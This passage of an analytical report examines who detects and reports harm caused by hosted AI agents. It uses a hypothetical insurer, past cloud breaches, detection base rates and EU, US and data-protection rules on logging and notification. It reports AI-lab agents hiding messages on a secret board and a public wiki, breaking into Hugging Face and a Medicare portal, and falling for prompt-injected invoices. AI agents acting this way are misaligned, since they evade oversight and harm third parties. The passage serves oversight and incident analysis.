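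Disclosures from several affected customers pointed to a breach at Snowflake, which Snowflake denied. According to CyberInsider, Mandiant found no evidence that the attackers had come through Snowflake's corporate systems, and attributed the thefts to stolen customer credentials. Under the ordinary cloud rule, that makes the thefts the customers' responsibility.

The customers also had reason to blame Snowflake, which had let them protect large databases with only a password. Snowflake was in the best position to notice similar suspicious sign-ins across many accounts, since each customer could see only its own. A vendor should look for such patterns even when its customers are careless with passwords.

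Snowflake then took over part of the customers' job by making multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, the default for password sign-ins in new accounts from October 2024. It also announced that it would block password-only sign-ins by November 2025, but revised the timetable after customers complained that the milestones were too complex. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* lists a final stage running from August to October 2026, more than two years after the thefts. Trial accounts and reader accounts, which give outsiders access to shared data, are exempt.

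Snowflake's *Strong Authentication Hub (Preview)* (2026) describes a tool that finds users who don't meet the new requirements and lets customers extend their deadlines. Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* presents the change as part of a "shared destiny model", which resembles Google Cloud's "shared fate". The slow timetable shows why a safe default is easier to set at launch. Introducing a daily payment limit for agents now would disrupt few customers, but in three years a provider might have to negotiate with thousands whose systems relied on having no limit.

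The new rules also ban passwords for accounts used by software. This matters for agents because an agent that queries a database usually signs in through such an account, and nobody is there to confirm the sign-in on a phone.

### Salesloft Drift, 2025

Drift is an AI chat assistant for company websites, sold by the software firm Salesloft. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records, and so gave Drift access tokens for that data. In August 2025 an intruder used tokens stolen from Drift to copy records from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers said that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected and that the thefts took place between about 8 and 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

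This case is the closest of the four to the insurer's agent, because an AI product on a vendor's servers had standing access to other companies' data. The intruder didn't need anyone's password, and multi-factor authentication would not have helped, because the customers had already approved Drift's access. Requests made with a stolen token could pass for Drift's normal work.

Cloudflare was a victim again. The intruder copied its support records between 12 and 17 August, and Cloudflare learned of the problem only on 23 August, from Salesforce and Salesloft. It could then use Salesforce's logs to reconstruct what the intruder had done. Cloudflare had caught the Okta intruder within a day, so even good security staff may not notice misuse of a trusted connection.

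Each party had a different part of the evidence. Salesforce had records of the queries but sold its most detailed event logs as an add-on, so some customers could investigate more thoroughly than others. Salesloft had the records needed to explain how the tokens had leaked. Its investigation found that the intruder had been in its GitHub account, where it kept code, between March and June. The vendors appear to have noticed the August thefts before most customers did, but Salesloft had missed the earlier intrusion that led to them.

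Okta, also a Drift customer, avoided the breach because it accepted connections to its Salesforce account only from approved network addresses. The insurer could apply the same restriction to its mailbox and claims database, so a token stolen from the provider would not work from an attacker's computer. This would not stop an attacker who controlled the agent through prompt injection, because the agent's requests would still come from the provider's usual addresses.

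### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Who noticed first | First evidence | Did every customer have it? | Time to notice | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Online | State Department | Log of mailbox access | No, it required a premium licence | Commerce heard 7 days after State's report; individuals after about 18 days | More free logs; 180-day retention |
| Okta | 1Password | Email about an administrator report | No, it went to the affected administrator; only Okta had the support log | Customers heard 20 days after 1Password's report | More monitoring; tighter session controls |
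| Snowflake | Mandiant | Stolen records | No, though customers had their own sign-in logs | Wider warnings began in May, after the April discovery | Compulsory second proof of identity, in stages |
| Salesloft Drift | Apparently Salesloft and Salesforce | Suspicious use of Drift's access | No, the most detailed logs cost extra | Cloudflare heard 3 days after the vendors revoked the tokens | Revoked tokens |

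Okta had the decisive log entries but overlooked them for two weeks, and the Commerce Department needed records that Microsoft had never collected. These cases are enough to show that a contract is wrong to assume the provider will always notice a breach, or that missing logs will turn up later.

Four cases can't show how often customers notice before vendors do. A vendor that stops an intruder within an hour usually faces no government inquiry and little press coverage, so its successes are less likely to become well known. The customers who noticed were also unusual. They included a foreign ministry, a password-management company and two sellers of security products, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare, which used their accounts of what happened to promote their own tools. A mid-sized insurer would probably have missed most of what these customers caught.

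The outsiders in these cases also left signs of their presence, such as an unfamiliar application or a session from Malaysia. When a forged invoice fools the insurer's agent, the payment comes from the usual agent, through the usual tool and for an amount within the limit. An alert like State's, which looks for unfamiliar applications, would not go off.

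## Who can recognise a harmful action

To recognise that payment as harmful, someone has to know the claim behind it is false, and the session record alone does not show that. The provider, the deployer and the affected third party each have different information to compare with the record.

A harmful action can look ordinary, as an Australian case from August 2026 shows. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity and signals-intelligence agency, describes an AI assistant that, without its user's approval, changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the period the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. The removal may have looked like any other cancellation in the gym's records. The customer who lost the place had the best reason to object, but probably couldn't tell that an agent was involved.

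### What each party can compare

The provider runs agents for many deployers, so it can notice the same event in several places. Suppose an attacker sends a forged invoice with hidden instructions to thirty insurers, and each insurer's agent sends a claimant's bank details to the same web address. Each insurer sees only one odd invoice in a busy mailbox. The web request leaves from the provider's servers, as in ShadowLeak, so it doesn't appear in any insurer's network logs. The claimants won't notice until somebody uses their details. But the provider can see thirty unrelated customers' agents contacting an unfamiliar address on the same morning. It can also check the model's written reasoning for signs that an agent has started following instructions from a document.

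The provider has no such advantage when a payment is wrong because of something only the insurer knows. For example, the agent might pay €450 into an account that the insurer's fraud team linked to a false claim two years ago. If the team keeps its list in a system the agent can't read, the provider can't tell that the account is suspect. No outsider will complain either, because the only one who knows about the claim is the person who made it. The insurer can catch this payment by checking the account against its list. It also knows which repair shops it normally pays, how many freezer claims usually follow a power cut, and which database queries a household claim requires.

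Some mistakes look normal to both the AI provider and the insurer. If the agent misreads a policyholder's €180 receipt as €18, it pays the right person an amount well below the limit. Fraud checks mostly look for payments that are too large, so this one would probably pass. The policyholder can see that €162 is missing, but if the payment comes with a polite explanation, they may assume that the policy covers no more and not complain. The insurer could print a reference number on every reply so that its staff can find the session behind a disputed payment.

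There may also be harm that none of them can recognise alone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, argues that agents from different organisations can fail together in ways that no single organisation's controls can address. An insurer that controls every agent in its claims process can inspect the whole process. But if its agent started negotiating repair prices with agents run by several garages, the insurer could inspect only its own side. Prices might then rise gradually over hundreds of conversations, none of which looked wrong.

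### Why most alerts are false

Harmful sessions are probably rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. A hypothetical provider runs one million sessions a month, ten of which are harmful. Its detector flags 90% of the harmful sessions and 0.1% of the harmless ones, so it raises nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones.

The share of alerts that are true depends on the sensitivity *s*, the false-positive rate *f* and the proportion of all sessions that are harmful, *p*:

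*share of true alerts = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)*

With *p* at 0.00001, the share is about 0.9%. A tenfold rise in harmful sessions would raise it to only about 8%.

Suppose the provider sends each alert to the deployer concerned, which checks it against its own knowledge, such as its list of suspicious accounts. This second check keeps 95% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones. The table also shows the results if deployers applied the same check, with the same error rates, to every session without the provider's help.

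| Method | Harmful sessions flagged, out of 10 | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's detector alone | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Deployers' check alone | 9.5 | About 20,000 | 0.05% |
| Provider's detector, then deployers' check | About 8.6 | About 20 | 30% |

The combination misses slightly more harmful sessions than either method alone, but it leaves far fewer alerts to investigate. At half an hour per alert, the provider's detector alone creates about 500 hours of work a month, compared with about 14 hours after the deployers' check.

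This is a strong argument for sharing alerts, but the alerts have to be specific. If the provider reports only "unusual activity" on the insurer's account, the insurer cannot check anything. The insurer needs the session number, the tool call that raised suspicion, the payee or web address involved and the reason for the alert. It should also tell the provider what it finds. If the insurer confirms that an invoice was forged, the provider can search other customers' sessions for the same text and may find harmful sessions that its detector missed.

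If the million sessions were split equally among 1,000 deployers, each would receive about one alert a month, but a true alert only about once every nine years. Staff who had dismissed a hundred alerts in a row would probably dismiss the next one too. Deployers therefore need software to do most of the second check, and smaller ones might need the provider to supply it.

The deployers' error rates may be too optimistic. A check that wrongly flags 2% of ordinary sessions could wrongly flag a much larger share of the provider's false alerts, because those sessions are already unusual. If it flagged 20% of them, about 200 false alerts would remain and only 4% of the final alerts would be true. The 95% figure could also be too high, since a well-made forgery that barely triggered the provider's detector might also match a genuine policy and a plausible receipt. Even a correct alert can't prevent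 the payment if it arrives after the bank transfer, though it may help to recover the €450.

### Laboratory agents that reached outside systems

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their own agents had entered other organisations' systems. The companies should have been unusually well placed to notice, because they had built the models, were running most of the agents themselves and held most of the records. Their disclosures are some of the best available evidence on how quickly a company recognises harm by an agent it controls.

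The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI's staff had not noticed for weeks that agents in its tests were secretly exchanging messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published later that month, also describes a failure to understand the warning signs. The messages began on 12 May, and in late May an internal team saw some of them and some forbidden internet access. But the leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board or realise how significant the messages were. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed its tests, and the agents were back online by 8 July. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 10 and 13 July.

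Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it used a language model to sort its security alerts, and several related signals revealed the attack. The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. A provider's safeguards can therefore hinder a victim's attempt to understand an attack.

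When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible or which model they used. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach at around that time, still unaware that the agents were its own. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI then realised that its own agents were responsible, which it announced on 21 July. Hugging Face had therefore recognised the harm before OpenAI, which held the records of the agents' activity, knew that its agents had caused it.

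In the Australian case, by contrast, the affected organisation apparently noticed nothing. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, and such a brief intrusion leaves little visible damage.

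OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It took 29 more days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Its email of 10 September went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

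Anthropic also found its incidents by reviewing past records, more than 141,000 of them by its 30 July disclosure, according to Axios. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that the disclosure covered three cases of unauthorised access, one of them undetected for months. Anthropic later added a fourth. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four happened in tests built by one outside partner, and that Anthropic notified everyone affected.

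These incidents were hard to recognise from the transcripts alone. In the tests, the models were instructed to attack computer systems and told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A transcript of an agent attacking its target would therefore look correct to anyone who did not know that, because of a mistake in the network settings, the target was real.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, far rarer than in the hypothetical example. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have raised about 481,000 false alerts in those transcripts. The rate of incidents could be different in customers' sessions, but a provider looking for rare harm needs either a much more precise detector or a good idea of what to look for.

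Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

| Incident | Date of action | Date of discovery | Who discovered it | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 10–13 July | By 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI announced its role on 21 July |
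| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI | Email to the agency on 10 September |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | At least one case months before its discovery | First three by 30 July, a fourth later | Anthropic | First public disclosure on 30 July; affected parties also told |
| Google's Gemini | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Public told after nearly two months |

Outsiders were also the first to notice some lower-level disruption. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 September that OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki, as a message board for about two months. The wiki's moderators had begun deleting the agents' pages in June. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, later counted more than 15,000 edits by agents. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, but this was only a clue because anyone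 can choose such a name. On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that the group had found more affected websites. The moderators could see unwanted pages on their own site, but finding the wider pattern required comparing several sites.

### From laboratory tests to customers' agents

These cases show that a company can control an agent, hold most of its records and still fail to recognise harm for weeks. The insurer would therefore be unwise to assume that the provider will warn it about a bad payment just because the payment is in the session record.

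The evidence is indirect, though, because most of these agents were in training or tests, not working for customers. OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Anthropic believes that the misaligned behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. Real attacks are also harder to spot in tests that ask agents to carry out attacks. If the insurer's claims agent started looking for passwords, the search would stand out much more.

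Other differences make customers' agents harder to monitor. OpenAI knew what its own agents were supposed to be doing, whereas a provider has to infer what a customer wants from the customer's instructions. The provider may also have promised not to keep or read the customer's sessions. The payment the insurer worries about would look much less suspicious than a break-in.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard companies look. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face break-in, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring software, which then found more of the same behaviour in old records. Past failures to notice incidents may therefore overstate how hard it is to detect the same kind again,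 but they are a reasonable guide to how companies handle a new kind.

Providers also have to decide which harms to look for first. An OpenAI spokesperson told ITPro that the company was prioritising its review by the type and severity of the impact on third parties, while also examining less serious abuse such as spam-like activity (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). This order is sensible when there are billions of runs to check, but it would put the insurer's €450 payment near the bottom of the list. The insurer has a much stronger reason to look for such payments itself.

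### Monitoring and confidentiality

Despite these failures, only the provider can catch some kinds of misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it had detected in September. A group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, dividing the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. Each target could see at most the activity on its own systems, and Anthropic's other customers could see none of it. Because the attackers controlled the accounts, a rule that left monitoring to the deployer would have put them in charge of monitoring their own activity.

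The argument against such monitoring is that it exposes innocent customers' private data. The provider's software has to process sessions that may contain medical reports, legal advice or business plans, and it will sometimes flag harmless ones. In the hypothetical example, if the provider's staff opened every flagged session, they would read about 111 harmless ones for each harmful one. Even a customer that trusts the provider may reasonably object, because every extra reader could leak the material or lose control of an account. Hugging Face likewise saw a benefit in using its own machines to analyse the attack, because neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left its environment.

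Sharing alerts with deployers would reduce this problem. If the provider's software flags one of the insurer's sessions, it can alert the insurer before anyone at the provider opens the session. The insurer's staff are already entitled to see the claim and are better at judging it than the provider's staff. The provider's reviewers would then need to read the session only if the insurer asked for help or did not answer a serious alert.

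Alerting the deployer first would be a mistake when the provider suspects the deployer, since the alert would warn the attacker. In those cases the provider's reviewers have to look first, and the contract should specify what level of suspicion allows this. Stolen credentials are harder to handle because the deployer is innocent but the thief may be able to read messages in the account. The provider should send alerts about stolen credentials to a security contact outside the account.

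How much the provider needs to read also depends on the harm. To spot thirty agents contacting the same web address, its software needs only the addresses, times and account numbers, not the claimants' emails. If the provider kept those details longer than the full text, it could still run some searches across customers while holding less confidential information, although web addresses can contain private data. To detect a hidden instruction from the agent's reasoning, the software needs the text, at least while the session is running. Automated filters can still do this under zero data retention, but the provider cannot search the text later. A hospital or law firm might accept that limit, while an insurer whose agent reads strangers' emails and pays claims has more reason to let the provider keep the text for a few weeks.

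## Legal duties to keep agent logs

An insurer that wants its provider to keep session text for a few weeks must currently arrange this through the contract or the product's settings. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of some AI systems for at least six months, but that duty has not started yet and probably won't cover the insurer's claims agent. Financial regulation does cover the agent because it belongs to an insurer. Data-protection law limits what the insurer and its provider may keep.

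### The AI Act's three logging rules

The Act's logging rules apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. In these rules, the "provider" is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls this company the "system provider". It may not be the company that runs the servers.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be designed so they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and let both the system provider and the deployer monitor the system in use. The article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who checked a match. For other systems, it doesn't specify fields such as the web addresses an agent visited.

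Kainan and Hershman (2026), who work for the software company JFrog, write in *Agentic process evidence* that no widely adopted standard fills this gap. They propose their own format, mainly for coding agents. It requires a session number, the harness version and an ordered list of events, but the model's identity is optional.

The other two rules concern storage. *Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires system providers to keep these logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Paragraph 6 of *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, gives deployers the same duty, also limited to logs under their control. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already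 requires.

These rules were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them without changing the text of the three articles. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. The exemption is hard to apply to a hosted agent, because the provider can change the harness for all its customers at once. A deployer could therefore lose the exemption through a change it did not choose.

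### Whether the claims agent is high-risk

The insurer's agent appears to fall outside the high-risk category for two separate reasons. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude motor and home insurance. They also exclude claims management, even for health insurance, because checking a claim and calculating the payment differ from assessing a customer's risk or setting a premium.

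A small change to the agent's job could make it high-risk. The insurer might sell its motor customers accident cover, which the draft treats as health insurance. If the insurer told the agent to recommend whose accident cover to cancel after a claim, the agent would be assessing risk. Giving that task to a second agent might not avoid the high-risk classification because, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, the draft considers an agentic system's linked actions together if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose.

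The guidelines are not legally binding. Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Other uses are harder to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 AI uses in which nearly 40% did not clearly fit any risk category.

### Logs "under their control"

If the insurer started selling health insurance and had a hosted agent set the premiums, that use would be high-risk. From December 2027, the insurer would therefore have to retain any of the agent's logs that it controls.

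On a narrow reading, a company controls only the logs it stores. Under full hosting, the provider stores the session record, so the insurer's duty would cover few, if any, logs. The insurer has database and payment logs, but its own software produces those, and the duty applies to logs that the AI system generates.

On a broader reading, a company also controls records that it can download, preserve or delete. Anthropic's customers can do all three with the event history of Managed Agents, so they would have to keep it for six months. A business using a finished application would still have no log to keep if the application doesn't provide one.

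The broader reading of "control" is more convincing, because a customer that can erase a record decides whether it is kept. This reading also fits Article 13 of the Act, which requires a system's instructions to explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect and store its logs. The German privacy blog datenschutz notizen describes retention as a shared duty in which each party keeps the logs it controls, but this doesn't settle what control means.

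Neither reading clearly requires a deployer to obtain logs it doesn't have. A careful company that exports every session must therefore store the exports, while a company that never asks for logs may avoid the duty. Deployers must also monitor high-risk systems, which is difficult without records, but Article 26 lets financial institutions meet the monitoring requirement by following the governance rules in financial law.

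A company's legal role can also change. If the insurer gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk purpose that its supplier did not intend, the insurer replaces the supplier as the system provider. The insurer then has the storage duties of both a system provider and a deployer, but each covers only logs under its control. The company that runs the servers holds the session record, but neither duty applies to it. On the narrow reading, nobody would have a duty under these articles to keep the record.

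The 2026 amendments partly close this gap. The original supplier must give the new system provider the information and reasonably expected technical access it needs to comply, unless the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A system provider and the suppliers of its models, tools and services must also agree in writing what information and access the system provider needs. Breaking either rule can now lead to a fine. The insurer could use the written agreement to require six months of storage or continuous delivery of the logs.

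A provider may not be able to avoid responsibility with a single disclaimer in its terms of service. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Commission's draft treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer is not enough if those documents also show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

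The Commission also has to write guidelines on how Article 26 applies, and these could define "control". In the meantime, the EU's AI Office has gained the power to order companies it supervises to retain data it needs to check compliance. It supervises, among others, providers that developed the model their system uses. Such an order can't recover records that were already deleted.

### Oversight without enough information

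Keeping a log is only part of supervising an agent. Article 14 requires system providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret their output and stop them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a system provider can't do this well without detailed information about the model. The Act requires model developers to give other companies a "good understanding" of a model's capabilities and limitations, but a developer might try to meet this requirement with a few general warnings. The system provider would then be responsible for oversight without the information it needs.

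This argument is strongest when different companies supply the model and the system. If the provider developed its own model, it already has the information, and the information gap is between the provider and the deployer. But if the insurer becomes the system provider by giving a hosted agent a high-risk purpose, it has the problem the paper describes.

The written agreement could answer part of the objection, because it must cover the information and technical access that the system provider needs from a model supplier. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that contracts will produce enough cooperation. Their doubt is reasonable when a mid-sized insurer is negotiating with a large AI company, although the possibility of a fine gives the supplier a reason to cooperate.

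The paper also criticises the Act for placing light duties on deployers, who are closest to what the agent does. It argues that the Act doesn't clearly require deployers to carry out the oversight measures that system providers design. This seems to understate Article 26, which requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act. If the instructions require a person to approve every large premium increase, a deployer that skips the approval is not following them.

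Some oversight also needs little knowledge of the model. Kainan and Hershman point out that the provider does not choose the tools, credentials and checks in each customer's system. They want the customer to check a record of the agent's work against the task and its own policies before accepting the result. The insurer would still need the session record, but it could use this method to reject a premium that breaks its pricing rules even if it can't explain why the model chose that premium.

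### Financial and government rules

For the existing claims agent, insurance and financial law matter more than the AI Act's logging rules. In August 2025 the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2025), published an opinion on AI governance that covers record-keeping. According to the law firm William Fry, the opinion explains how existing laws apply to insurance AI that is neither prohibited nor high-risk, and adds no new requirements. AAE (2025), the European actuaries' association, lists the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) among these laws.

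DORA has applied to banks, most insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A firm that uses an outside technology supplier remains fully responsible for meeting its legal duties, and DORA prescribes terms for the contract. If the service supports a critical or important function, which for an insurer probably includes paying claims, the contract must give the firm and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit. The AI Act's storage rules cover only the logs a company controls, whereas DORA requires the firm to obtain those rights from its supplier.

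DORA's technical standards also require firms to log network traffic and system activity, protect the logs against tampering and detect logging failures. Firms choose a retention period that suits the purpose of each log.

These rules don't guarantee the insurer a copy of every session. An audit right lets it inspect the provider's work, but an inspection can take weeks to arrange. DORA also requires suppliers to help with technology incidents, free or at a price agreed beforehand. The insurer could probably demand this help if a forged invoice made the agent leak bank details. But if the agent misread €180 as €18, the mistake might not count as an incident, because no one had compromised the system's security.

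US federal agencies have more specific rules. In August 2021 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-21-31, which lists the types of logs agencies must keep, including logs from cloud services. Agencies must keep most types for 12 months in storage that staff can search easily, then for another 18 months in cheaper, slower storage. They must keep complete copies of network traffic, which take up far more space, for only 72 hours.

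| Rule | Who has the duty | Main requirement | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 19 | System provider of a high-risk system | Keep logs under its control | Six months |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Keep logs under its control | Six months; financial institutions follow financial record-keeping rules |
| DORA | Most financial firms | Keep security logs and obtain audit rights over important suppliers | The firm sets the period |
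| M-21-31 | US federal agencies | Keep listed types of logs | 30 months for most types |

A detailed rule can still fail if the supplier doesn't collect the data. M-21-31 was already in place when intruders read the Commerce Department's email in 2023, but the department did not have the detailed mailbox log. The memorandum also predates hosted agents, so its list of required logs was not designed to cover a model's reasoning or the sequence of its tool calls.

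### Agents outside these rules

Many business agents fall outside all of these rules. For example, a furniture shop might use a hosted agent to answer complaints and issue refunds. The agent is probably not high-risk, and the shop is neither a financial firm nor a federal agency. The same is probably true of agents that book hotel rooms, write advertisements or update a company's website. Such an agent could make the same €450 mistake as the insurer's, but none of these laws would require anyone to keep its session record.

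More general laws still require some records. The shop has to keep accounts, which would show the refund but not why the agent issued it. The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity rules require cloud companies to log activity on their own systems, and a company that hosts agents could count as one. However, those logs are meant to protect the provider's systems, so they may not let a customer reconstruct a refund.

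Data-protection law gives the shop a limited right to check its provider. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the shop is normally the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data. The provider is normally its processor, which handles the data on the shop's behalf. A processor must allow audits and supply the information needed to show that it follows the GDPR's rules for processors. These rights concern the handling of personal data, so they don't create a general duty to record everything an agent does.

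### Limits on what companies may keep

The GDPR also limits logging. Its data minimisation principle allows the use of only the personal data necessary for a stated purpose, and a related rule prohibits keeping identifiable data longer than that purpose requires. The insurer may have good reason to keep the amount, payee and approval for a disputed payment, but it would find it harder to justify keeping a driver's full medical report in the log of every session that opened it. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk, though the data remain personal if the insurer can still connect the codes to people.

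People can also ask a company to erase their data. The insurer can refuse if a law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim. Because the claims agent is probably not high-risk, the insurer can't use the AI Act's six-month rule to refuse. It could still keep the evidence it needs for a dispute over a payment, but it couldn't keep every medical report just in case.

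If the insurer does have to erase a report, it must delete the report from the claims database, along with any copies in session records or in exports to a monitoring company. The insurer therefore needs to know in which sessions the agent opened the report, and its provider must be able to delete part of a session's record without destroying the rest.

Deletion can conflict with protection against tampering. With the simple hash chain shown earlier, anyone checking the log needs the full text of every record, so deleting a medical report would make part of the chain impossible to verify. A modified chain avoids this:

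*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, H(sᵢ, rᵢ))*

The added *sᵢ* is a secret random value. The provider stores the inner hash, *H(sᵢ, rᵢ)*, separately. If the insurer has to erase the report, the provider deletes *rᵢ* and *sᵢ* but keeps the inner hash, so an investigator can still verify the order of the remaining events. Because *sᵢ* is also deleted, someone who obtained the log could not confirm a guess about the deleted text by hashing it.

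## Who must tell whom after an incident

A session record helps people harmed by an incident only if whoever reads it tells them. Under most breach-notification laws, the supplier that handles the data tells its customer, and the customer tells the regulator and the people affected. For the insurer's agent, the provider is the supplier and the insurer is the customer. Newer laws on AI incidents mostly require reports to governments instead. Neither kind of law clearly covers an agent that pays the wrong person or breaks into a stranger's computer.

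### The two-step chain

Article 33 of the GDPR requires a processor, such as the insurer's provider, to tell the controller about a personal data breach "without undue delay after becoming aware" of it. The controller, here the insurer, must notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware itself, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It can send the details in phases, but it must explain why if it notifies the authority late. When the risk to people is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell them too.

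The US rule for health data, part of HIPAA, works the same way. It calls the supplier a "business associate" and the customer, such as a hospital or health insurer, a "covered entity". California's rule applies to any business that holds personal data it does not own. The EU's NIS2 directive instead makes some suppliers, including cloud companies, report directly to a national authority.

| Law | Supplier's notice | Customer's notice to the regulator | Customer's notice to individuals |
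|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | To the customer, without undue delay | Within 72 hours, unless risk is unlikely | Without undue delay, if the risk is high |
| HIPAA | To the customer, within 60 days | Within 60 days for 500 people or more; smaller breaches within 60 days of the year's end | Within 60 days |
| California | To the data's owner, "immediately following discovery" | Within 15 days of telling individuals, if more than 500 residents are affected | Within 30 days |
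| NIS2 | To the authority: a warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours, a final report one month later | Only if NIS2 covers the customer too | No general duty |

HIPAA's 60 days are a maximum, and both companies must also act without unreasonable delay. Until the end of 2025, California required prompt notice but set no number of days. An amendment, SB 446, introduced a 30-day limit on 1 January 2026, with exceptions for police requests and for the time a company needs to determine the scope of a breach and restore its systems.

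NIS2 also requires a supplier to tell its customers, "where appropriate", about a significant incident that is likely to affect the service they receive. This wording fits an outage better than a leak, because an agent that leaks medical reports may still process claims normally.

The European rules may become looser. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's reporting deadline from 72 hours to 96 and requiring a report to the authority only when the risk to people is high. A single online portal would receive reports under the GDPR, NIS2 and DORA, the financial-sector rules. The proposal would still set no deadline in hours for the provider to notify the insurer, although the other steps depend on that notice.

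### What starts a clock

A notification clock consists of a time limit and the event that starts it, and the event often matters more. Under the GDPR, the clock starts when a company becomes aware of a breach. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, says in its breach notification guidelines that a company is aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The company may first investigate for a short time. An alert about an unfamiliar web address might therefore not start the clock, but a session record showing medical reports in the outgoing request would.

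The board treats the customer as aware once its supplier has informed it. This was deliberate, since a 2017 draft by the board's predecessor treated the customer as aware as soon as the supplier was, and the final version dropped that rule. If the provider investigates for three weeks before telling the insurer, the insurer's 72 hours start only when it is told. The insurer has missed no deadline, even though the claimants have spent three weeks not knowing that a stranger has their medical reports. The board recommends that suppliers notify promptly and send further details as they find them. Suppliers don't have to assess the risk to people first, because that is the customer's job.

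However, a customer may be penalised for a late report even when its supplier caused the delay. In December 2020 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter's Irish company €450,000, partly for reporting a breach late. The Irish company was the controller and its American parent, Twitter Inc., was the processor. The parent's staff had recognised a possible data breach by 3 January 2019, but because of a mistake in their procedure they didn't tell the Irish company's data-protection officer. The Irish company learned of the breach on 7 January and reported it the next day, within 72 hours of hearing about it. The regulator decided the Irish company should have known by 3 January, because a controller has to make sure its processor's reporting process works.

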